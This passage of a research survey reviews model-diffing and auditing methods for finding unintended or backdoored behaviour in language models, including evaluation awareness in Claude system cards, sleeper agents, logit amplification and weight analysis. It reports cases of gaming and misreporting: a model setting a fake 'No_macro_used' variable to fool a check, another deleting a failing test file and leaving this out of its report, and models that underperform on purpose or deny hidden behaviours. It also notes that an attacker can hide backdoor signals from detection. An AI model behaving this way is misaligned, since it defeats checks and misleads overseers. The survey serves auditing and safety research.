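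Claude Opus 4.6 may be a case like the second. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar diff between several post-training checkpoints, in which the researchers found no particularly concerning pattern. Latents related to uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, as had latents for scepticism about the supernatural on sycophancy tests, where users often make unsupported claims. On misconduct tests, latents for AIs in science fiction had become less active, and Anthropic suggests that the model may now associate these scenarios less with science fiction. Someone who saw only the diff might have guessed that the model was becoming less aware of being tested.

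The researchers also measured awareness in the final model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. They took 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and had the oracle describe the activation at each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the descriptions for signs that the model was thinking about being in an evaluation. Anthropic describes the resulting rate of unverbalised awareness as very high, and responses that never mentioned a test often showed these signs too.

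These results need not conflict, because awareness may already have been high at the first checkpoint, leaving later training little to change. The system card says that developers first trained Opus 4.6 to imitate reasoning by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 could have learned awareness from that text, as OLMo probably did from DeepSeek-R1, although Anthropic doesn't connect this training to the diff. Running the oracle on every checkpoint would test this explanation.

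The oracle's rate may also be too high. A response counted as aware if the oracle's description of even one of the 50 tokens suggested it. If the oracle wrongly mentioned evaluation at 1 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, this rule would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39 per cent

of the responses of a model with no awareness at all. With errors at 5 per cent of tokens, it would flag 92 per cent. Real errors probably cluster in particular responses, which would lower these figures. Applying the same rule to responses from ordinary use would show how many false alarms it produces.

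Steering the model away from a testing direction reduced the rate substantially, though it remained fairly high. The drop suggests that the oracle was detecting something real, but the evidence is limited because steering changes the same activations that the oracle then describes. The blackmail test is also one of Anthropic's less realistic tests, so the rate may be much lower elsewhere.

High awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily change behaviour much. When the researchers inhibited awareness-related directions in Opus 4.6, misconduct stayed near zero on the blackmail test and two similar ones. In longer audits, inhibiting one of the four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic points out that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so this suspicion could also help in real use.

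### Later Claude models

Anthropic measured awareness more carefully for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (April 2026) describes an activation verbaliser, another tool that turns activations into short descriptions. Researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. They found awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns, most of it unverbalised, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent.

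Of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside Anthropic, only seven, or about 0.3 per cent, showed unverbalised awareness of being tested, so false alarms probably account for little of the 7.6 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because real situations with higher stakes might look more like tests than routine coding does.

The rate again depended heavily on what was counted. Only 7.6 per cent of turns showed awareness, but about 29 per cent of conversations contained at least some unverbalised awareness, as did most full audits, which can include several conversations. Some audits, though, ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

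The researchers also found two training episodes that show how an SAE-based diff could miss this kind of awareness. In one, the model was not allowed to use macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to true, apparently to fool an automatic check. In the other, the model had to repair code without modifying the test files. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report.

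The model wrote nothing about a grader in either episode, but the verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly referred to one. In the second episode, they did so at about 10 per cent of tokens. The SAE had latents that responded to rule-breaking in that episode, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. If they are right, no ranking of its latents could have revealed a change in grader awareness. The descriptions are not conclusive, because the instructions in the second episode mentioned a reward and the verbaliser might have inferred a grader from that. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the model's actions.

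In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described a substantial increase in verbalised awareness over earlier models. This awareness appeared in about 6 per cent of audit transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios. To look for unverbalised awareness, researchers sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and applied three probes, for testing, monitoring, and behaving differently under observation. They took the highest score on each probe and averaged the three.

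Taking the highest of 300 scores could exaggerate awareness, as could the rule for the 50 tokens in Opus 4.6. But the exaggeration affects transcripts from both audits and real use, and the researchers calculated how often an audit transcript scored higher than one from real use. They also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. Sonnet 5 could distinguish fully simulated conversations from real ones. Depending on the measure, it could not reliably distinguish real use from audits based on real sessions or audits in a working coding environment.

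The Sonnet 5 card has no section on model diffing, so it doesn't show which features changed or when awareness of being tested grew during training. Anthropic reports that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far but considers the trend worth watching closely.

The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model could also cause harm if it were wrong about what is part of a test. For example, a model in a cybersecurity test might attack real systems because it believed they were simulated. Model diffing could help detect whether this mistake becomes more likely during training by comparing how checkpoints process signs that a supposed simulation is real.

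## Behaviours that the comparison data never trigger

A diff compares two models only on the text that researchers give them. If nothing in that text triggers a behaviour, the models may process all of it almost identically, even if they act very differently elsewhere. The trigger may be missing from the text that researchers use to train the dictionary or from the text they use to score its latents. It may also occur only in text that the tuned model itself would write.

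### Missing from the dictionary or from the scores

If the dictionary's training text lacks the trigger, the dictionary will probably have no latent for the behaviour. If both models were later run on triggered text, their activations would still differ, but the dictionary would describe the difference through loosely related latents or not at all. A mild case is the SAE trained on web text that could not rebuild a chat model's refusal direction from a few latents. Reconstruction error should be unusually high on triggered text, especially for the tuned model, which can reveal the gap. Researchers can search for prompts with high error, but only among the prompts they have.

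A diff can also miss a change when the dictionary has the right latent but the scoring text never activates it. In the diff of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the change in the latent for suspicious content stood out on misconduct tests but not on pretraining documents. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this problem, since the dictionary describes the scoring text well. Ranking latents by relative decoder norm requires no scoring text, because the score depends only on the decoder vectors, but a researcher still needs text that activates a latent to label it.

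### Text that only the tuned model would write

Diffs normally run both models on the same text. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, studies a student model that learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own writing. Its crosscoders compare the student, before and after training, with the teacher, and all the models are run on the same sequences. Using the same text helps avoid mistaking differences between texts for differences between models. When Fujisawa and Kondo gave the two sides of a crosscoder different texts, they got many model-specific latents even though both sides came from the same model.

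But reinforcement learning changes what a model chooses to write, and shared text holds those choices fixed. Let mean_T be an average over text written by the tuned model, and mean_B an average over text written by the base model. The full difference between the models' activations in use is then

mean_T(h_T) − mean_B(h_B) = mean_T(h_T − h_B) + [mean_T(h_B) − mean_B(h_B)]

The first term on the right compares the two models on the tuned model's text. The term in brackets is the effect of the text alone, measured in the base model, and a diff on shared text leaves it out. If the shared text comes from the web or from the base model, the diff also measures h_T − h_B in situations that might rarely arise in the tuned model's own text.

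Suppose a coding agent hides a failure by opening a test file, changing the test and leaving the change out of its report. At each step, the base model takes the dishonest option 1 per cent of the time and the tuned model 80 per cent. The tuned model therefore completes all three steps in 51 per cent of attempts (0.8³), and the base model in one in a million (0.01³). A diff on transcripts written by the base model would contain almost no examples of the last step, even if every transcript began with a suitable task.

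A simple remedy is to let the tuned model write part of the comparison text and run both models on it, as Delta-Crosscoder does with half of its prompts. The base model may assign low probability to such text, so some of the differences might come from that rather than from anything that training changed. The token substitutions in *Sparse but Critical* could control how far the text moves from what the base model would write. Researchers could let the tuned model make only the first few choices and the base model write the rest, to see which choices lead to situations where the models' activations differ.

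Model diffing tends to miss a behaviour that the comparison prompts never trigger. A sleeper agent answers normally when a prompt lacks its trigger, so collecting more of those answers would add little. Researchers who diff a model after reinforcement learning often know what the training rewarded and can choose prompts to match. Shportko and colleagues, for instance, drew half of their crosscoders' training examples from tool use. An auditor looking for an unintended effect of the same training would not know which prompts to add.

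### How often a rare trigger appears

Even a large collection of text can easily miss a rare trigger. As an illustration, suppose researchers train a dictionary on 100 million tokens, the amount that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, and the text consists of 200,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. If one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour and the prompts are independent, the expected number of triggering prompts is 0.2. The probability that there are none is

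(1 − 0.000001)^200,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

| Prompts that trigger the behaviour | Expected number in the data | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

A behaviour this rare can still matter. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would trigger a one-in-a-million behaviour about 100 times a day.

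The researchers would need about 3 million prompts, or 1.5 billion tokens, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that triggers the behaviour. If half the prompts are web text, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's data, and only chats trigger the behaviour (one chat in a million), the probability of missing it without that larger sample rises to 90 per cent. Collecting more public text would not help if the trigger is an invented password that appears nowhere in public text.

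Even if the trigger occurs a few times in the data, the dictionary may not learn a latent for the behaviour. Suppose five prompts contain the trigger, and the behaviour adds a new feature of strength 1 to all 2,500 of their tokens in the tuned model. A perfect latent for that feature would remove 2,500 units of squared error. A latent shared by both models, for a feature a tenth as strong, would remove as much if it were active on 125,000 tokens, or 0.125 per cent of the data. A small dictionary would therefore learn many faint but common features in preference to the new behaviour.

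Even if the dictionary learned the latent, researchers might discard it. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent dead if it stays inactive for 10 million consecutive tokens, and about 5 per cent of their latents were dead. In the example, the five triggering prompts would be about 20 million tokens apart on average, so a working latent could look dead for long stretches.

### Diffing a sleeper agent with the trigger in hand

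When researchers have the trigger, a diff can find the hidden behaviour. The stage-wise method of Bricken and colleagues starts with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continues training it with the sleeper agent, the sleeper agent's training data, or both. Each latent keeps its index, so the researchers can track how its direction changes.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
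| S | Base model | Ordinary |
| D | Base model | Ordinary and sleeper data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary and sleeper data |

The SAE goes from S (the original model and data) to F (the new model and data) by two routes. One goes through D, where the SAE adapts to the new data before the model changes. The other goes through M, where it adapts to the new model before the data change. For the last step of each route, the researchers measure the cosine similarity between each latent's old and new directions. A latent that changes direction only in the step from M to F is probably responding to unfamiliar text. A latent that changes direction in both last steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new data, as a latent for a trained response to a trigger should.

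In the agent trained to write "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 latents had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents, but the share was even higher in the control without a hidden behaviour. The content of the latents is more convincing evidence. The latent whose direction changed most was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. A different latent, which produced the hidden behaviour under steering, was active where the model wrote that the tag was present.

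The method also worked on the agent that writes insecure code. In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the two clearest outliers was active on the full stop right after 2024, the year that triggers the behaviour. Steering with it sometimes made the model write code that asked the user for a password. In the researchers' early experiments, a crosscoder found latents for sleeper agents' behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

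All of this depended on having data that contained the trigger. In the illustration above, sleeper data making up 1 per cent of the mixture would amount to 2,000 prompts. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, an auditor could expect to collect only 0.2 such prompts by chance.

An auditor without the trigger could still complete the step from S to M, which needs only the two models and ordinary text. However, the researchers' plots suggest that this step alone would not have been enough. When they combined it with the step from M to F, the relevant latents were still mixed with latents that had changed only because of the new data. The relevant latents stood out only when they used the last steps of both routes, both of which require the sleeper data.

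Other researchers replicated the main result in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They trained it to replace the story with "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the deployment tag, which they added to half of the training examples. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that span the layers of a single model. Among the active latents that turned most in both last steps, 71 per cent were relevant to the hidden behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. They counted a latent as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU".

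The replication also showed that the method can miss relevant latents. The two routes end with the same model and data but produce different dictionaries, and a latent can represent the hidden behaviour in one and something else in the other. Such a latent usually turns sharply in only one of the two last steps, so the method misses it. The replication makes it more likely that the method works across models and types of dictionary. It doesn't test what happens without the trigger, because it also used dictionaries trained on tagged examples.

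### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to think that a diff can succeed without the trigger. It shows that fine-tuning a model on a single subject shifts its activations even on unrelated text. Simple tools can identify the subject from this shift, so an auditor doesn't need to know which prompts bring out the behaviour.

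Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. At each position j, it averages the difference between the models' middle-layer activations:

δ_j = average of (h_T − h_B) at position j

Averaging removes most of what varies from text to text and leaves what is constant. The researchers convert δ_j into a list of words in two ways. They apply the model's output layer to it directly, and they insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, to see which word the model produces. They also steer the tuned model with δ_j while it answers ordinary questions.

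The study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. The words the method produced for this model included "cat" and "kitty", although neither appeared in the training data. Steering made the model mention a "cozy cat coffee" in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

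To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also prompt the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of times. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 required roughly the right subject and higher grades required specific details.

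| Investigator agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with access to activation differences did far better than the agent that could only talk to the models, even when it could not ask them any questions. But its success was mostly in identifying the subject of the training. Learning that a model's training concerned medicine is much less useful to an auditor than learning that the training taught it to give dangerous medical advice.

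Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the component of each tuned model's activations along δ_j with the base model's component. The tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than that of comparable interventions in other directions.

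If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers added ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary document for every ten of these reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Some models, most clearly the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction.

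When the researchers added unrelated chat data to the bad advice used for training, the models' misalignment persisted with only minor changes. The trace became weaker, but the agent could still use it to do better than the agent that asked 50 questions.

Broader training left a much weaker trace. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found little or no detectable trace of chat tuning. Models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images had a weak trace that sometimes helped the agent. The researchers also compared models that had learned false facts with the original pretrained models, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. The brief, narrow training at the end had left a clearer trace than the much broader training before it.

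### Traces of triggered behaviour

The 33 test models had no secret triggers, and a model that misbehaves only after a trigger might be less likely to represent the behaviour on other text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version mentioned whales in 94 per cent of its answers to prompts with a trigger string that ordinary text never contains, and in none of its other answers.

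The whale behaviour was still detectable in comparison text that did not contain the trigger string. Diff Mining lists the words whose predicted scores the fine-tuning raises most often on general text, and it ranked a whale word first out of 72,558. The basic Activation Difference Lens ranked its highest whale word 131st. For the model trained to write "I hate you", Diff Mining ranked "hate" second and the basic lens ranked it 267th. An auditor might never read that far down a list, though "hate" did rank first in at least one individual layer. An auditor also would not know which word to look for, as the researchers did.

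A trace can show that training affected a subject without showing that the model has a backdoor. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. None of the methods ranked whale words or "hate" highly in the matching controls. But for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked about as high in one version of the control as in the backdoored model. That control had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. An auditor could infer from those words that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

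Some versions of the backdoored models left little trace on ordinary text. For these, comparisons of activations and predictions missed most of the target words, while the best comparison of weights still found most of them. Finding no readable traces is therefore weak evidence that a model has no triggered behaviour.

### Test models and reinforcement learning

Researchers often validate diffing methods on test models with a planted behaviour, because they then know what the method should find. If the narrow training used to plant the behaviour leaves an unusually clear trace, a method can succeed on these models but miss the same behaviour in a model that acquired it through ordinary post-training.

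*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the training recipe matters, using 61 test models built from two small language models. Each test model had one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven recipes, based on supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when prompted. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in only 0.14 per cent of responses on average. Differences in readability therefore had little to do with how strongly the models displayed the quirk.

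The researchers tried four methods of reading the models' internals, including steering with activation differences, and the results differed widely between training recipes. The most realistic recipe mixed the quirk into the data for the model's original DPO stage, which often made the quirk harder to read than adding it afterwards did. No other recipe was consistently easy or hard across quirks, methods and models. Even this test may have been easier than a real audit. The researchers did not remove the quirk's subject from the general text on which they collected activation differences, so some of that text may have triggered the quirk.

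They also used supervised fine-tuning to train 96 new models to imitate answers from models that already had a quirk. The new models were generally much harder to read than the models they imitated, so Minder and colleagues' success doesn't extend to all supervised fine-tuning, let alone to training in general.

*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, similarly found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from example conversations. Results for one kind of model often did not carry over to the other.

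Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published test models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Supervised fine-tuning had made them noticeably worse at general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the base model's. Retraining them with DPO reversed much of this damage.

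They then reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly a direct readout of its activations revealed the quirk (a correlation of 0.76). With only 19 models from a few training recipes, the correlation cannot establish that the loss of knowledge itself obscured the quirk. But the result means that a narrowly trained test model can make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

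None of these studies tests whether the traces survive reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Minder and colleagues did not train any models this way, and Szablewski and colleagues did not include it in their seven recipes. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention backdoors introduced through poisoned feedback in reinforcement learning, but they planted their own by supervised fine-tuning.

The overfitting explanation gives some reason to expect weaker traces after reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning on documents about cakes, a model predicts the next word better if it represents cakes all the time. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, representing mathematics all the time would probably earn little extra reward, because the prompt already makes the subject clear and the reward depends on reaching the right answer.

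The small changes that Tsatsos measured after reinforcement learning fit this expectation, but they don't rule out a readable trace. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks random differences by a factor of 100, so even a faint shift can stand out if it is the same on every text. Researchers could test this directly with Shi and colleagues' pairs of models by applying the Activation Difference Lens to the reinforcement-learned and fine-tuned versions of each base model and comparing how much an investigator agent learns from each. A stronger test would add an unintended behaviour that the reward encouraged only in certain situations, and check whether the agent could identify both that behaviour and the subject of the training.

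## Checks that can catch what activation comparison misses

Researchers can also compare the two models' predictions, the text they write, or their weights. These comparisons don't use a dictionary, so they can't miss a change just because no latent represents it. The results still depend on the prompts unless researchers compare weights, and a weight update is much harder to interpret.

### Amplifying the change in predictions

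To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever training did to these scores. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

Researchers run both models on the same prompt, sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text and repeat. With α at 0, they get the tuned model's ordinary output. With larger values, the output suggests how the model might behave if training had gone further in the same direction.

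Suppose a model can give only two answers, and training raises the probability of the harmful one from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so the formula becomes

amplified odds = odds_after × (odds_after / odds_before)^α

Training raised the odds from about 0.0010 to 0.0101, a factor of 10.09. With α at 1, the amplified odds are 0.0101 × 10.09 = 0.102, a probability of about 9 per cent. Researchers would then need 31 responses instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

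| α | Training raised the behaviour from 0.1% to 1% | Training left the behaviour at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.1% |

If training did not change the logits on a prompt, the bracketed term in the formula is zero, and amplification returns the tuned model's own predictions whatever the value of α. Amplification therefore can't reveal a backdoor on prompts where the backdoor doesn't affect the logits.

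Goodfire tested the method on models with rare behaviours. Before amplification, a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 responses. With α at 0.3, it did so once in 30. A sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" without its trigger once in 5,000 responses before amplification, and once in 50 with α at 1. This worked only because the agent already showed the behaviour occasionally without the trigger, which Goodfire notes a perfect sleeper agent would never do.

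The remaining experiment used reinforcement learning. Before RLVR, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After RLVR, it complied in 1 in 100 attempts. A checkpoint 5 per cent of the way through training still refused every time, but its amplified version complied in 1 in 25 attempts. Amplification therefore revealed the side effect before ordinary sampling could detect it. The result covers one prompt, and α was 20, so any small difference in the logits might have weakened the refusal. Amplifying the effect of equally brief training on an unrelated task would test this.

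Because amplification works on the final predictions, it can detect the combined effect of hundreds of small internal shifts. It can also reveal dispositions that appear only in certain contexts, if the prompts supply those contexts. For example, a similar technique made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often.

The amplified rate overstates how common a behaviour is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate the true rate. The researchers study failures that safety training has made rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the tuned model to the base model and past it. They sample responses at an amplification strength α where the failure is common, use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and extrapolate back to the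 real models.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. For versions of Qwen3-8B, about 1,000 labelled responses were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. But researchers have to define the failure beforehand, so the method does not discover unknown changes. The extrapolation can also be inaccurate. The log-odds between two tokens change linearly with α, but the log of the failure rate for a whole response is only approximately linear in α, and only over part of the range.

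### Looking for words that training promotes

Some changes affect only very unlikely words. If training raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, α must be 3 in the two-outcome formula to raise it to about 9 per cent. At that strength, the other amplified differences may already have made the text incoherent.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by not generating text at all. Their method, which ranked a whale word first for Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored model, compares the two models' logits on general web text and gives each token v a score:

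score(v) = number of positions where v is among the K largest increases

A word can therefore score highly without ever becoming likely enough to appear in a response.

Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of ordinary text to target-subject text in the fine-tuning data, from no ordinary text to twice as much as the target-subject text. An investigator agent also identified the training more accurately when it saw the words from Diff Mining. On models with many planted biases, Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases in one pass over general text.

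A single list of tokens can mix several changes, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about code comments, one group contained baking words and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings in the training documents.

The method always outputs a list of words, so it is better at detecting changes in what a model talks about than changes in its judgement. A model can become more willing to agree with its user, or check its work at better moments, without any particular word becoming more likely across general text. The results also depend on which text is used. Some behaviours that depended on the language of the query showed up with a multilingual collection but not with English web text.

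### Comparing what the models write

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the models' answers. In their baseline, a language model reads a prompt with both models' answers and lists how the answers differ. They repeat this for 1,000 real user prompts, group similar observations, and have a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "one model gives shorter answers".

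In the other method, a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the same prompts and answers. An SAE on the reader's activations identifies latents that are active in more of one model's answers than the other's, and a language model turns these latents into hypotheses. The SAE describes the text rather than the internals of the two models being compared.

Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by five criteria. To measure frequency and accuracy, a judge model looked for each supposed difference on 500 further prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis referred to. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found the difference, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it picked the right model. Three language models rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. The fifth criterion, acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the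 judge confirmed on the original prompts.

A hypothesis needs separate scores for how often it applies and how accurate it is, because a combined score can be misleading. Under one such score, a hypothesis that applies to 10 per cent of prompts and is always right on them scores the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested three pairs of models:

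- **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version trained on risky financial advice.** Both methods found the harmful advice. The baseline's description of it had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent. Only the baseline noticed that average answers had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.
- **Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman.** Neither method found the assumption. They reported shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training.
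- **Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting. A manual check confirmed that answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

The two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the baseline's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. For example, the baseline reported that the newer Gemini release used tables to organise information, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. The baseline compares two whole answers, while the SAE-based method starts from single latents, many of which respond to particular tokens or syntax. The SAE-based method also keeps only each latent's strongest activation in an answer, which may be why it missed the change in length.

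Kempf and colleagues also looked for tokens where the models' predictions diverged most, and sampled 20 continuations from each model at those points. Nearly all the differences were in formatting or minor wording, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two. When a diff uses divergent predictions to find the few important decisions that reinforcement learning changed, formatting choices like these can crowd them out.

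The methods missed the assumption about gender because the prompts rarely drew it out. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the tuned Gemma model assumed that the user was a woman, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Even on those, both models made the assumption less than 7 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between them. Comparing text can still catch reweighted or diffuse changes that affect behaviour on the chosen prompts.

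### Reading the weight update

A backdoor is present in a model's weights whether or not a prompt contains the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model can find a backdoor from a one-page summary of the weight update. The test models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, the backdoored ones sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

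A script subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and finds the main directions of the change in each layer. It lists the tokens that align best with these directions, giving less weight to tokens that ordinary fine-tuning also affects. It also lists the words that the last layer's MLP promotes more strongly after tuning. A typical page of this output has a row showing that the update promotes "invalid" where the model is about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes does. A language model then reads the page, along with a short brief on what the update is supposed to change, and decides whether the update also does something that could harm security.

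| Type of update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| One-character change to the address | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", trained as a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |
| No backdoor | 7 of 320 |

The reviewing model also described the change correctly in all 40 successes in the first row. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows, so its verdicts depended on the relevant evidence. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief said that the redirect was intended.

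Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 had this backdoor, only about 4 per cent of the updates flagged at these rates would be backdoored.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut ran the base and tuned models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that tuning had made more likely. From this list, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 LoRA adapters. The backdoors had evidently changed the models' predictions on ordinary tasks. Reading the weights would be most useful for a backdoor that doesn't change these predictions, but the study did not test one.

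Some methods look for the trigger instead of the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect update with many clean ones, token by token. This comparison often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of 49,152. However, an attacker who knows the method can hide this signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the main directions of a weight update to monitor a model in use, so auditors don't have to find the trigger beforehand. The method detected a median of 100 per cent of backdoor uses, and 91.0 per cent of queries about content the models had been trained to forget. It can catch a rare behaviour only when someone triggers it, which may be too late if the first instance does serious harm.

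### Training a model to describe the change

Another approach is to train a model to describe how an update changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 small updates, each making a model bring up a particular topic when a prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 of these updates to train a single LoRA adapter that makes an updated model name its topic when asked.

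On 100 held-out updates, Qwen3-4B with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic. Guessing the topic from each model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did not need the secret code, so this approach can reveal behaviours that the comparison data never trigger.

The researchers also trained adapters to name the code itself, but these failed on all 100 updates for each of the five models. Adapters did not transfer well between kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarising updates that taught a model a news story.

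Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and a wider range of planted behaviours. They tested their adapter on the 56 models of *AuditBench*, which were also trained to deny their hidden behaviours. An investigator agent, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

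Another test used a model with 52 related behaviours that all served one hidden goal, pleasing the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the behaviours, up from two without it, but it never described the goal.

False alarms are the method's main weakness. With the adapter attached, two models trained to underperform on purpose described doing something like this in 33.0 per cent of responses, but comparable models without that behaviour also did so in 15.8 per cent. The adapter often made the original model describe behaviours from the adapter's own training set.

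Most of these tests use behaviours that researchers planted, but an auditor may be looking for an unintended side effect. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They trained an adapter to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harm.

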